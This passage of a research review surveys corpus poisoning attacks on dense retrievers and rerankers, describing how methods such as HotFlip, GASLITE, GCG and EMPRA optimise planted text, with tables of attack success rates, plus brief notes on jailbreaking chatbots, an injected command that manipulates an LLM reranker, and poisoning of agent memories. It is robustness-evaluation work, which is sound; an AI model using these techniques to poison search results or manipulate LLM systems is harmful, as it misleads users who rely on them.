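Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran Zhong and colleagues' code and sped it up. The original program compared the draft with each query in a batch separately and added up the gradients, which took about four hours per passage on an NVIDIA L40 graphics card. Li and colleagues instead compared the draft with the batch's mean vector. This change and more efficient batch processing cut the time to 15 minutes, so one card could produce fifty passages in about half a day instead of more than eight days.

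The table gives the percentage of test queries for which at least one of 50 planted passages ranked in the top 20. DPR-NQ is the version of Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever trained only on Natural Questions, and DPR-multi is the version trained on several datasets.

| Retriever | Natural Questions: original | Rerun | Faster version | MS MARCO: original | Rerun | Faster version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
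| Contriever | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| Contriever-MS | 80.9 | 96.0 | 95.4 | 34.9 | 95.3 | 90.7 |
| DPR-NQ | 18.8 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| DPR-multi | 28.3 | 24.4 | 31.5 | 16.3 | 25.6 | 30.2 |
| ANCE | 34.3 | 34.5 | 43.4 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 19.5 |

The rerun confirmed that Contriever is very easy to attack and that DPR and ANCE are much harder. But Contriever-MS was far more vulnerable than the original paper reported. With a single passage on Natural Questions, the attack reached 48.4% in the rerun, compared with 0.5% in the original. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error, and their email to the original authors had gone unanswered. But the gap also appears with 10 and 50 passages and on both datasets, so one misprint can't explain it. The original figure of 34.9% for MS MARCO made the model look much safer than it is.

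The faster version did better than the rerun on several models, but the mean vector can't be the reason, because for any given batch the gradient for the mean is exactly the mean of the gradients. The differences must come from something else, such as the choice of batches or the random starting passages. Random starts made a large difference when the attacker planted only one passage. Five runs of the faster version against Contriever on Natural Questions averaged 73.1%, with a standard deviation of 19.9 percentage points. With ten passages, the standard deviation fell to 0.4 points.

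The MS MARCO columns are also less precise than they look. All five of the rerun's figures are multiples of 1/43, which suggests that Li and colleagues tested on the 43 queries of TREC Deep Learning 2019. If so, the 4.7% for DPR-NQ represents only two queries. The original program was also so slow that Li and colleagues could run it only once with 50 passages.

### GASLITE

GASLITE builds on HotFlip's estimate but makes better use of it. The passage consists of the attacker's message, which stays fixed, and an ending of 100 tokens, which the program optimises. The ending starts as ordinary text from a small language model. In each of 100 rounds, GASLITE then does the following:

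1. It makes 50 copies of the draft, changes one random token in each, and averages the gradients over all 50.
2. It picks 20 positions at random.
3. At the first position, it shortlists 128 tokens using the averaged gradient, computes their exact scores and keeps the best. It then moves to the next position and works on the updated draft.

Averaging gradients over many slightly different drafts helps because a single gradient gives the slope at one exact text, and each swap changes that text. The averaged slope is a better guide to the effect of a swap. Making up to 20 swaps per round saves time because they all share one set of gradients. The estimates become somewhat outdated as the draft changes, but checking the exact scores prevents any swap that would weaken the passage.

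GASLITE also checks that each candidate keeps the same tokens when it is converted to text and back. The search works on tokens, but the attacker plants text, which the retriever may split into different tokens. For example, BERT's tokens "di", "se", "rc" and "itia" join to form "disercitia", which BERT then splits into "di", "ser", "cit" and "ia". GASLITE discards such candidates because the planted text wouldn't get the score that the search computed.

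Ben-Tov and Sharif removed each of these features in turn. With each version of the attack, they built a single passage about Harry Potter to target E5, and repeated this five times. They measured success on the same queries used for the optimisation because they wanted to test the search rather than how well the passage generalises.

| Version | Cosine similarity to the mean query | Queries with the passage in the top ten |
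| --- | --- | --- |
| Full GASLITE | 0.975 | 84.6% |
| One swap per round | 0.973 | 80.7% |
| No re-tokenisation check | 0.971 | 74.4% |
| No gradient averaging | 0.966 | 71.2% |

The losses are 4, 10 and 13 percentage points, or 5% to 16% of the full version's success rate. The smallest loss may be due to chance, as the rates varied by 2 to 7 points between runs. The similarities differ by less than 0.01, yet the success rates differ by up to 13 points. On E5 even unrelated texts score about 0.7, so scores fall within a narrow range and a small gain in similarity can move a passage above many others.

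The speed of the search mattered more than any of these features. When Ben-Tov and Sharif turned off gradient averaging and compared the draft with each query separately instead of with the mean, success fell from 71.2% to 7.2%. The two objectives have the same value for any draft, so the drop comes from the slower search. They caution that they had tuned their program for the mean vector, which may exaggerate the gap.

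Even with the mean vector, GASLITE needs nearly an hour per passage for a model of E5's size on a consumer graphics card, which is practical for an attacker who plants ten passages. Ten GASLITE passages reached the top ten for an average of 61% of unseen queries across nine retrievers and eight concepts, compared with 16% for Zhong and colleagues' method, which was given slightly more computing time.

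### GCG, ARCA and what the search methods share

Two similar methods from research on language models make one swap at a time. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues designed in 2023 to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, uses gradients to list promising tokens for every position. It draws several hundred swaps at random from these lists, scores them all exactly and keeps the best. ARCA, which Jones and colleagues designed, also in 2023, to search for undesirable behaviour in language models, averages the gradient over several substitutions at one position. GASLITE extends this averaging to substitutions throughout the text.

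Ben-Tov and Sharif compared GASLITE with GCG and ARCA, which they adapted to the mean-vector objective. Each method had 4,000 seconds to build a passage about Harry Potter against E5. GASLITE reached the highest similarity and success rate, and its results varied least over five runs.

Ben-Tov and Sharif later got a different result in TROPT, where they ran 14 methods against four retrievers, including two versions of Qwen3-Embedding, on the same eight concepts with three runs each. They gave every method the same amount of computation and ranked the methods on each of the 96 tasks by the similarity they reached. The best average ranks went to PAL (2.31), MAC (2.48) and GCG (3.14). PAL is a variant of GCG that samples candidates differently, and MAC is a variant that blends gradients from earlier rounds into the current one. Differences of less than about two ranks were not statistically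 significant, so the results don't show which of these three is best.

GASLITE didn't make the top three, but it ran with settings carried over from the chatbot experiments. It averaged 10 gradients instead of 50, made 7 swaps per round instead of 20, and optimised 30 tokens instead of 100. The two comparisons therefore show that the ranking depends on the settings, but they don't establish which method is best. An evaluator who wants a tight lower bound on vulnerability should run more than one method and tune each of them.

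TROPT treats all of these methods as solutions to one problem. The attacker looks for a short text t, the trigger, that minimises a loss L:

t* = argmin_t Σᵢ L( M(aᵢ ⊕ t ⊕ bᵢ), yᵢ )

M is the model, aᵢ and bᵢ are the fixed texts before and after the trigger, ⊕ joins texts, and yᵢ is the desired output. To poison a collection, the attacker sets a to the message, leaves b empty, sets y to the mean query vector, and uses the negative similarity as the loss. To attack a chatbot, the attacker sets a to the harmful request and y to the beginning of a compliant answer. The attacker can use the same search method in both cases. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the methods ranked much the same on retrievers as on chatbots, with a correlation of 0.94. They also adapted a gradient-free chatbot attack to an OpenAI embedding model whose weights are secret.

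Researchers studying retrievers have been slow to use this overlap. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that attacks on retrievers still mostly rely on older, weaker methods, although better ones have been available for chatbots since 2023. Published attack success rates for dense retrievers may therefore be low because the attacks are weak rather than because the retrievers are robust.

The gradient may also contribute less than the name "white-box attack" suggests. In the chatbot experiments, a version of PAL that replaced the gradient with random numbers did about as well as GCG. Exact scoring of many candidates probably accounts for much of the attack's success.

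### Searching among vectors instead of words

Another approach is to optimise in continuous space, where gradients can change the whole text at once, then convert the result into words. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack of this kind that needs no sample queries. The attack takes a document that already ranks high and looks for a nonsensical text with nearly the same vector, which should then rank high for the same queries.

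They first trained a reconstruction model for each retriever. It takes the vectors that the retriever computes for the individual tokens of a document and predicts the tokens. On Wikipedia text that it hadn't seen in training, it got 98% to 99% of them right. To attack a document, they encode it into token vectors v and train a small network φ to shift these vectors, minimising

L = MSE(φ(v), v) − min(CE, λ)

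MSE is the mean squared distance between the shifted and original vectors, so the first term keeps the new text close to the old one in the retriever's space. CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as the reconstruction model assigns lower probability to the original tokens, so the second term pushes the wording away from the original. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so without the cap λ (set to 5) the network could keep lowering the loss by moving further from the original wording. At the end, the reconstruction model outputs the most likely token at each position.

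Li and colleagues tested this on the retriever SimLM with up to 100 queries from each of six datasets. Generating an adversarial document took about two minutes, roughly a quarter of the time that the accelerated HotFlip took. This excludes the time spent training the reconstruction model on MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages. The documents also had far lower perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. On TREC Deep Learning 2019, their perplexity was 189, compared with 6,033 for HotFlip's.

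HotFlip got its planted document into the top ten more often than the continuous attack on all six datasets, although Li and colleagues describe the two as comparably effective. On Natural Questions, it did so for 77.3% of queries, against 49.0% for the continuous attack. The continuous attack looks better by their main measure, which counts a success when the planted document outranks the lowest-ranked relevant one. This is easy to do on TREC Deep Learning 2019, where a query has 95 relevant documents on average, and the continuous attack succeeded there 98.4% of the time. On Natural Questions, with about one relevant document per query, it succeeded 41.7% of the time and HotFlip 55.7%.

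The attack's weak point is probably the conversion of its optimised vectors back into text. Those vectors can lie very close to the original document's, but the retriever encodes the planted words afresh, and the loss doesn't ensure that this produces the same vectors. HotFlip avoids this problem by scoring real tokens at every step. The vector-based attack also has no place for a fixed message, so in this form it can fill search results with nonsense but can't advertise a product. An evaluator would use it mainly to test how a retriever handles texts that pass a perplexity filter.

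### Edits that target a reranker

A reranker processes the query and the passage together, so there are no separate query vectors to average. To promote one passage for 1,000 queries, the attacker has to run the model on 1,000 pairs for every draft, which may be one reason attacks on rerankers usually target a single known query. The attacker can still compute gradients, because the reranker's score f(q, d) for a query q and passage d is a smooth function of the passage's token embeddings. HotFlip's estimate works as before, with f in place of J.

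But attackers who edit an existing document often want to keep its meaning, so they can't just pick the token with the best estimate. For their one-word attack, Karmakar and colleagues average the query's word vectors, take the word closest to that average, and use the gradient only to decide where to put it. The vectors come from a separate word list built so that synonyms lie close together, not from the reranker.

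To find the position, they use a loss that compares the document with each rival d′ on the ranked list:

L = Σ_{d′ ≠ d} max(0, β − f(q, d) + f(q, d′))

A rival adds nothing to the loss once the document outscores it by the margin β. For example, if β = 1, the document scores 2, and its rivals score 4, 2.5 and 0.5, then the rivals contribute 3, 1.5 and 0. Karmakar and colleagues compute the gradient of this loss at every token, try inserting the word at each of the 20 positions where the gradient is largest, and keep the version with the highest exact score.

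The rivals' scores don't depend on the attacked document, so the gradient of L is the gradient of −f multiplied by the number of rivals the document doesn't yet beat by the margin, which is two in the example. The attacker would therefore get the same 20 positions by using the document's score alone. The loss behaves differently only when the document beats every rival by the margin, because its gradient is then zero.

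Searching for a good position to insert the word helped much more on the BERT reranker than on monoT5, a reranker built on Google's T5 language model. On the 43 queries of TREC Deep Learning 2019, inserting the word at the start of the document raised the document's rank in 56.6% of cases on BERT and 57.5% on monoT5. Gradient-guided insertion raised it in 91.0% of cases on BERT and 65.2% on monoT5. The guided version also tried 20 positions instead of one, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. A test with 20 random positions would separate the two effects, but Karmakar and colleagues didn't include one.

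When PRADA had access to monoT5's weights, its synonym substitutions raised 69.8% of the documents in the ranking, only slightly more than the one-word attack did. PRADA changed 9.7% of the documents' words, compared with 1.2% for the one-word attack.

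## How do retrievers and rerankers fare under white-box attack?

An attacker who has a retriever's weights can get a passage to the top for almost any single known query, but success on unseen queries varies widely between models. By inserting 100 passages into the same collection, Ben-Tov and Sharif reached the top ten for 94% of all queries on one retriever and 0.5% on another. Researchers have linked this variation to how a model scores passages, how its vectors are arranged and how large it is, but most of the evidence is correlational.

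### GASLITE against nine small retrievers

The nine retrievers have between 23 and 125 million parameters (learned weights), and all except Contriever had MS MARCO in their training data. GASLITE got a planted passage ranked first for every known query on all nine, so the table covers only unseen MS MARCO queries and gives the percentage of them with at least one planted passage in the top ten. The concept columns are averages over eight concepts, such as vaccines, mortgages and Harry Potter.

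| Retriever | Checkpoint | Scoring | One concept, 1 passage | One concept, 10 passages | All queries, 100 passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | contriever | Dot product | 99.9 | 100.0 | 93.6 |
| Contriever-MS | contriever-msmarco | Dot product | 99.2 | 99.9 | 53.9 |
| Arctic | snowflake-arctic-embed-m | Cosine | 51.4 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| E5 | e5-base-v2 | Cosine | 42.6 | 70.4 | 9.5 |
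| ANCE | msmarco-roberta-base-ance-firstp | Dot product | 29.2 | 61.0 | 12.9 |
| mMPNet | multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1 | Dot product | 24.7 | 55.6 | 5.7 |
| GTR-T5 | gtr-t5-base | Cosine | 17.0 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| MiniLM | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Cosine | 12.4 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| aMPNet | all-mpnet-base-v2 | Cosine | 5.0 | 26.5 | 0.5 |

In the last column, only four of the nine models fall in the 5% to 20% range that Ben-Tov and Sharif say covers most models. The two Contriever models are far above it, and GTR-T5, MiniLM and aMPNet are below it. On five of the nine models, the same passages reached the top 100 for more than half of all queries, which matters if a reranker then rescores those results.

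The concept attacks still worked on unseen queries that weren't near copies of the sample queries. For the 30% of unseen queries least similar to anything in the attacker's sample, success fell from 64% to 57% on the iPhone concept and from 72% to 59% on mortgages.

The collection made a larger difference. In the all-queries setting, 100 passages reached E5's top ten for 9.5% of queries on MS MARCO and 45.4% on Natural Questions. The rate rose from 12.9% to 41.3% for ANCE and from 0.9% to 3.7% for MiniLM. MiniLM therefore looks resistant on both collections, but E5 only on MS MARCO.

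A low success rate can mean that no small set of vectors would match enough queries, or that suitable vectors exist but the attack couldn't find text for them. The simulation that places vectors directly at the centres of the query groups helps to distinguish these cases. On aMPNet, 100 such vectors reached the top ten for only 1.1% of all queries, so better text would have helped very little unless the attacker also found better targets. On Arctic, they reached it for 81.1%, compared with 18.6% for the actual passages. A better search might therefore raise Arctic's success rate several-fold, which makes its low rate much weaker evidence of robustness than aMPNet's.

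Ben-Tov and Sharif also attacked three newer models. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and Stella (stella_en_1.5B_v5) are built on large language models, and GTE-ModernBERT (gte-modernbert-base) is built on an updated version of BERT. For known queries, the planted passage always reached the top ten and ranked first for 96% of queries on Qwen3 and Stella and 100% on GTE-ModernBERT. With ten passages per concept, the attack reached the top ten for 43.0% of unseen queries on Qwen3, 53.5% on GTE-ModernBERT and 20.3% on Stella. Only Stella did better than all nine older models.

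The rates behind these averages varied widely between concepts. On Qwen3, the rate was 74.2% for Harry Potter and 25.8% for the iPhone. For known queries on the same model, the attacker didn't need gradients, because copying the query into the passage ranked the passage first 98% of the time.

The concept results seem repeatable. Ben-Tov and Sharif reran the Harry Potter attack in TROPT on two retrievers, including E5, and ten passages succeeded for 72% to 76% of 62 unseen queries. GASLITE had originally reached 81% on E5.

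### HotFlip against larger retrievers

Li and colleagues tested mostly larger models in April 2026, using their accelerated version of HotFlip in the all-queries setting. They planted 10 or 50 passages of 50 tokens each and repeated every attack with five random seeds. The table gives the average percentage of unseen queries with a planted passage in the top 20, first for 10 passages and then for 50.

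| Retriever | Checkpoint | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | contriever-msmarco | 78.8 / 94.8 | 49.0 / 89.3 | 94.4 / 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | bge-m3 | 6.3 / 21.2 | 0.6 / 6.1 | 22.7 / 55.0 |
| Linq | Linq-Embed-Mistral | 4.5 / 14.8 | 0.0 / 0.7 | 15.6 / 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | reason-embed-qwen3-8b-0928 | 5.4 / 11.9 | 5.4 / 10.1 | 8.7 / 24.1 |
| DIVER | Diver-Retriever-4B | 10.6 / 20.7 | 5.6 / 8.4 | 3.7 / 13.5 |
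| Qwen3 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 1.3 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | ReasonIR-8B | 0.8 / 3.8 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.7 |
| GTE | gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

In this table, "Contriever" is the version fine-tuned on MS MARCO, which Ben-Tov and Sharif call Contriever-MS. "GTE" is a model with seven billion parameters, not the much smaller GTE-ModernBERT. The low rates for Qwen3 don't contradict the 43.0% above, because the model size, query setting and attack all differ.

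GTE is the only model on which the attack never succeeded, though a stronger attack might. The attack success rate on ReasonIR also stayed below 4% on all three datasets. Li and colleagues conclude that retrievers built on large language models resist white-box poisoning better than older encoder models, but they tested only two older models, Contriever and BGE-M3. BGE-M3 resisted the attack better on MS MARCO than DIVER and ReasonEmbed, which both build on large language models. The evidence is stronger for particular models, such as GTE and ReasonIR, than for retrievers built on large language models as a group.

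Li and colleagues' success rate can't be compared directly with Ben-Tov and Sharif's, although both studies tested contriever-msmarco on MS MARCO. Li and colleagues succeeded for 89.3% of queries with 50 HotFlip passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran Zhong and colleagues' HotFlip attack with 100 passages and succeeded for 2.3%, but they counted only the top ten results and required each passage to open with a fixed message. They also planted the passages as text, whereas Zhong and colleagues' test let the attacker set the model's input tokens directly. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's known-query tests, converting the tokens to text was the main reason the attack did poorly. GASLITE, which accounts for this conversion, reached 53.9% under the same rules as the 2.3% result.

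### Rerankers

The one-word attack by Karmakar and colleagues raised the rank of 91% of documents on a BERT reranker with the TREC Deep Learning 2019 queries. On the 54 queries of the 2020 edition, it succeeded in 87.1% of cases on BERT, with an average gain of 9.5 places, and in 59.5% on monoT5.

A weaker version of the attack uses no gradients and replaces the document word closest in meaning to the query word. On the 2019 queries, it succeeded in 38.1% of cases on BERT and 53.8% on monoT5. On monoT5 with the 2020 queries, the gradient-guided version succeeded about as often as the white-box version of PRADA (59.5% against 59.6%) while changing a third as many words.

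Documents in the middle of the list, at ranks of roughly 40 to 80, were the easiest to move. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that documents near the top already have nearly the highest score they can get, while those at the bottom are too far from the query's subject for one word to help. Alternatively, scores may be closer together in the middle of the list, so that a small increase is enough to pass a neighbour. Comparing score gains with rank gains at each starting position would help to decide between these explanations.

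An attacker who can add more than one word can still promote low-ranked documents. Song, Rush and Shmatikov showed this with the strings that moved articles from below rank 900 into the top ten.

There is less white-box evidence on rerankers built on large language models. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three gradient-based attacks on a product search system in which the language model Qwen3-8B reordered ten products and then recommended three. Each attack could add about 30 optimised tokens to the description of the product in tenth place. With the ten candidates held constant, the reranker moved the edited product into its top five only 4% to 8% of the time. A fixed command to favour the product, which requires no access to the model's weights, got it there 65% to 74% of the time.

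This doesn't show that the reranker resists white-box attack. The three attacks used Qwen3-8B's gradients, but they optimised the text to make the model name the product first in its recommendations. The reranker used the same weights with a different prompt and task. An attack aimed at the ranking output might do much better, and the success of the fixed command shows that this reranker was easy to manipulate. The gradient-based edits also made the descriptions match the query less well. When Yin and colleagues reran the retriever after the edits, about a quarter of the edited products dropped out of its top ten.

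### Dot products and long vectors

Ben-Tov and Sharif observed that dot-product retrievers were more vulnerable than cosine ones. In the concept setting with ten passages, the average attack success rate was 79% on their four dot-product models and 52% on their five cosine models. But the two Contriever models account for most of this gap. Without them, the dot-product average falls to 58%. The cosine models Arctic and E5 were also easier to attack than the other two dot-product models, ANCE and mMPNet.

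aMPNet and mMPNet allow a closer comparison because they start from the same pretrained model. The attack success rate was 26.5% for aMPNet, which uses cosine similarity, and 55.6% for mMPNet, which uses the dot product. This fits the explanation, but the two models also differ in their fine-tuning and in how they combine token vectors into one, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference.

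Contriever has another disadvantage on MS MARCO because it is the only one of the nine models not trained on it. Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that retrievers are easier to attack on kinds of queries they haven't seen in training. In the all-queries setting, the attack succeeded for 93.6% of queries on Contriever and 53.9% on the fine-tuned version, which is consistent with training on the collection helping.

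Measured vector lengths give more direct evidence. Among the dot-product models, the attack did best where its passages had the longest vectors. Ben-Tov and Sharif then restricted vector length on Contriever-MS by adding a penalty for long vectors to the attack's objective and discarding any planted passage whose vector was longer than that of every ordinary passage. With ten planted passages per concept, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to 9.6%. Both tests used the same model, so the drop is good evidence that the original attack depended on vector length.

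Contriever-MS might still be vulnerable if its passage vectors had normal lengths. The penalty makes the search harder, and Ben-Tov and Sharif expect better tuning to improve the result. They also simulated an attack using ideal vectors with a length that 1% of ordinary passages exceed, and 100 of these vectors still reached the top ten for 62.0% of all queries. An attacker who could find text that produces such vectors wouldn't need extreme lengths.

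Cosine scoring removes the advantage of long vectors but leaves other weaknesses. BGE-M3 and Linq both use it, yet an attack with 50 adversarial passages reached the top 20 for 55.0% of HotpotQA queries on BGE-M3 and 43.8% on Linq.

### Embeddings crowded into few directions

Some models give high similarity scores even to unrelated texts because the vectors they produce all point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Anisotropy raises the scores of ordinary passages as well as planted ones, so it isn't obvious why it would help an attacker.

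A simplified example shows one way it could. Suppose that every query and ordinary passage shares a common direction, which contributes 0.7 to each cosine similarity. The remaining 0.3 depends on how well the contents match, so a passage with content match t scores 0.7 + 0.3t. A planted passage meant for many queries might match each of them at only 0.3. If its vector had the same share of the common direction as the others, it would score 0.79. But the attacker can look for text that leans further towards the common direction, and the highest score available is

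√(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.85

The planted passage beats any ordinary passage with a content match below about 0.51. Without a common direction, it would score 0.3 and beat only passages with a match below 0.3. The advantage depends on finding text with such a vector, which may be difficult in practice.

Ben-Tov and Sharif found that cosine models were generally easier to attack when they were more anisotropic, meaning that their embeddings were more crowded together. This matches the vulnerability of E5, whose embeddings are crowded, and the greater resistance of MiniLM, whose embeddings are spread out. Arctic fits less well, because it was more vulnerable than E5 and GTR-T5 although its embeddings appear less crowded. In the known-query tests, the attacker's plain message had an average similarity of 0.17 to the unrelated target queries on Arctic, against 0.40 on GTR-T5 and 0.69 on E5, though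 this is only a rough measure of crowding.

*MemPoison* (2026), which attacks the stored memories of AI agents, also found that vulnerability tended to increase with anisotropy. Both studies include E5, MiniLM and aMPNet, so their results aren't fully independent.

Li and colleagues measured crowding as the average cosine similarity of 100,000 random pairs of passages. They left out Contriever because of its long vectors. Across the other seven retrievers, crowding had a correlation of 0.91 with the attack's success rate on MS MARCO, but they report no significant correlation on Natural Questions or HotpotQA. The MS MARCO correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the seven success rates were below 1%, so it largely reflects the difference between those four models and the other three. It is also one of 36 correlations they computed between two measures of the vectors'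 arrangement and various kinds of robustness.

A fine-tuning experiment tested whether spreading out document vectors makes a retriever more robust. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B was fine-tuned with a penalty on similarity between documents, which lowered the average similarity on FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers, from 0.80 to 0.14 without changing retrieval quality. This brought no consistent improvement on five kinds of altered queries: misspelled, reordered, paraphrased, with synonyms, and with common words such as "the" removed.

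Crowding had correlated strongly with sensitivity to misspellings and synonyms across models, so this result is a reason not to treat such correlations as causal. But Li and colleagues didn't attack the modified model with planted passages, so we don't yet know whether spreading out a retriever's vectors protects it from poisoning. Running the same white-box attack on the model before and after the change would answer this.

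### Model size

Li and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, attacks with 50 planted passages succeeded for 25.1% of queries against the smallest model and 11.0% against the largest. The success rate also fell with size on MS MARCO, but on Natural Questions it was slightly lower for the middle model than for the largest.

Larger models may be more robust, or they may only be harder to attack with a fixed amount of search. Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect the second explanation for Stella, because they developed GASLITE on much smaller models. The comparison between sizes would be fairer if each attack ran until its success rate stopped rising.

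Model size predicts robustness poorly across model families. Linq has seven billion parameters, but the attack succeeded on it for 43.8% of HotpotQA queries, far more than on the smallest Qwen3. MiniLM is the smallest of the nine models that GASLITE attacked and the second most resistant. Training can also matter more than size. ReasonEmbed and Qwen3-Embedding-8B both build on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but ReasonEmbed was trained for queries that require reasoning. With Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the attack succeeded about twice as often on ReasonEmbed as on Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With MS MARCO, it succeeded for 10.1% of queries on ReasonEmbed and 0.3% on Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

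Even the largest models offer little protection when the attacker targets a single known query. Chang and colleagues attacked a range of retrievers on FiQA, from small open models to proprietary ones from OpenAI and Voyage, using only the vectors that the models returned. Larger, newer and proprietary models were no more resistant to the attack.

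## What can attacks without the model's weights reveal?

An attacker without the model's weights can still get unwanted text to the top of the results, in some tests about as often as an attacker with full access. The methods differ in how much they observe of the target. The simplest methods copy the query into a passage without observing the target at all. The most demanding use a commercial provider to compute a vector for every draft of the passage.

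### Copying the query

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, pasted the query at the start of randomly chosen passages and counted how often the result ranked in the top five. They tested five dense retrievers and four rerankers on the 97 queries of TREC Deep Learning 2019 and 2020. With one copy of the query, 0% to 18.4% of the passages reached the top five, depending on the retriever, and with three copies, 34.0% to 46.8% did. On the rerankers, the rates were 8.5% to 36.9% with one copy and 42.5% to 61.2% with three, but these passages competed with only 100 candidates instead of 8.8 million.

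The surrounding text made a large difference. When the passage was random words instead of real sentences, three copies of the query put it in the retrievers' top five 53.4% to 74.6% of the time. Tamber and Lin suggest that a meaningless passage has little content of its own to compete with the query. A passage already near the top is also easier to promote. One copy of the query moved passages from fifth place to first in 54.6% of cases on the retriever BGE-large and 71.1% on the reranker MonoT5-large.

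The attack's success also depends on the type of query. In SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, the queries are full claims such as "Insomnia can be effectively treated with cognitive behavioral therapy." Adding one copy of such a claim to random passages put 42.3% of them in BGE-large's top five, compared with 1.4% for the web search queries.

These results help explain why other studies disagree about how well the method works. Chang and colleagues found it weak when they attached the query to an unrelated instruction, which reached the top five for only about 20% of queries on ArguAna. When the planted text was false information about the query's subject, adding the query put it in Contriever's top five for 97% to 100% of queries on three datasets. On HotpotQA, the false information always reached the top five, even without the added query.

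### Adding unwanted content to a relevant passage

An attacker can also add unwanted content to a relevant passage. Tamber and Lin took passages that each model ranked highly and added one random sentence to the end. The altered passages ranked in the top five 53.8% to 83.9% of the time with retrievers and 88.0% to 97.3% of the time with rerankers. When the sentence came first, the rates fell to 33.2% to 66.4% for retrievers and 42.1% to 74.4% for rerankers.

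Hateful sentences did better than random ones on all nine models. On BGE-large, passages that opened with a hateful sentence reached the top five 79.4% of the time, against 56.3% for random sentences. Sentence length may explain the gap, but the models clearly didn't penalise the hateful content.

A high rank may not be a mistake here, because the passage still answers the query. The models learn to score relevance, and harmfulness is a separate property. A content filter may be better suited to removing harmful passages, although developers can also train a retriever to score them lower.

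An attacker must see the target's results to find out which passages it ranks highest, but one with no access to the target can have a chatbot write a relevant passage instead. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write passages of about 100 words and put a random sentence at the start of each. These passages reached the retrievers' top five 37.5% to 72.6% of the time and ranked first 14.6% to 38.8%.

### EMPRA

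Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *EMPRA*, attack rerankers by adding a sentence that suits both the query and the document:

1. They compute a vector for each sentence of the document with a sentence encoder that is separate from the target.
2. They move this vector in small steps towards the vector of an "anchor" text, which can be the query, the top-ranked document or a sentence from that document. A limit on the changes keeps the vector close to the original sentence.
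3. They convert the new vector back into words.
4. They try the new sentence at every position in the document and keep the version with the highest combined score for coherence and relevance.

The combined score is α × coherence + (1 − α) × relevance, where α sets the balance. The coherence score comes from a BERT model that predicts whether one piece of text follows another, and the relevance score from a ready-made ranking model.

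Bigdeli and colleagues call the method "surrogate-agnostic" because it doesn't require training a model to imitate the target. But the ready-made ranking model that chooses the final text is still a surrogate, and the attack works only to the extent that the target also ranks that text highly. The attacker also needs one ranked list from the target if the anchor comes from the target's top result.

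The attack was tested on 1,000 MS MARCO queries, with 1,000 candidates per query. Almost 96% of the attacked documents from ranks 51 to 100 rose into the top ten, as did 65% of those from ranks 996 to 1,000. Rerankers are therefore vulnerable to attackers who have almost no access to them. Because the anchor can be the query itself, some of the gain may come from query wording, which an attacker could add without using this method.

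### SentAttack

*SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can submit queries but sees only the top results, typically ten. It criticizes earlier attacks for assuming the attacker could see as many as 1,000.

One attack collects more documents from a system that returns short lists by submitting each returned document as a new query. The first query gives ten documents, and submitting those gives up to 100 more. This works only if the system accepts whole documents as queries. The attack then trains a surrogate retriever to score the original top ten above both the second-round documents and the results of other queries.

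To promote a document, they collect texts related to the target query in the same way and group them by the vectors the surrogate assigns them. They join the document to a representative text from each group, then use the surrogate's gradients to replace words with synonyms that bring the combined text closer to both the query and the representative text.

SentAttack is a black-box attack because it never uses the target's weights. It uses the gradients of a surrogate model, which needs many ranked lists for training. Unlike PRADA, which checks each synonym against the target's ranking, SentAttack chooses its final text by the surrogate's score alone.

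Wei and colleagues report that SentAttack outperformed earlier attacks on MS MARCO, especially for documents that started with a low rank. Part of the improvement probably comes from joining the document to a relevant text, since Tamber and Lin got high ranks from a similar combination without using gradients.

### Similarity scores: NONSENSE

NONSENSE, which Gupta released in November 2026, searches one character at a time using only similarity scores. It rejects any string containing a query word of three or more characters, so copying the query can't produce a high score.

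For the query "Do Vegetarians Get Enough Protein?", E5 scored the best relevant passage at 0.837 and the finished string at 0.880. The table shows the percentage of queries where the string outscored the best passage that human judges had marked relevant. SciDocs contains scientific papers, and the last two columns cover question forums about Android phones and the English language.

| Model | SciFact | SciDocs | FiQA | ArguAna | NFCorpus | Android | English |
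| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E5 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 94.5 | 97.7 |
| Contriever | 95.6 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 75.9 | 99.0 | 67.2 | 77.3 |
| BGE-base | 85.2 | 87.1 | 80.7 | 45.6 | 92.8 | 73.4 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.0 | 95.3 | 68.8 | 42.2 | 92.6 | 75.0 | 76.6 |
| BGE-M3 | 82.4 | 94.9 | 67.6 | 19.1 | 94.1 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| ColBERTv2 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 39.5 | 2.3 | 59.8 | 32.0 | 60.9 |

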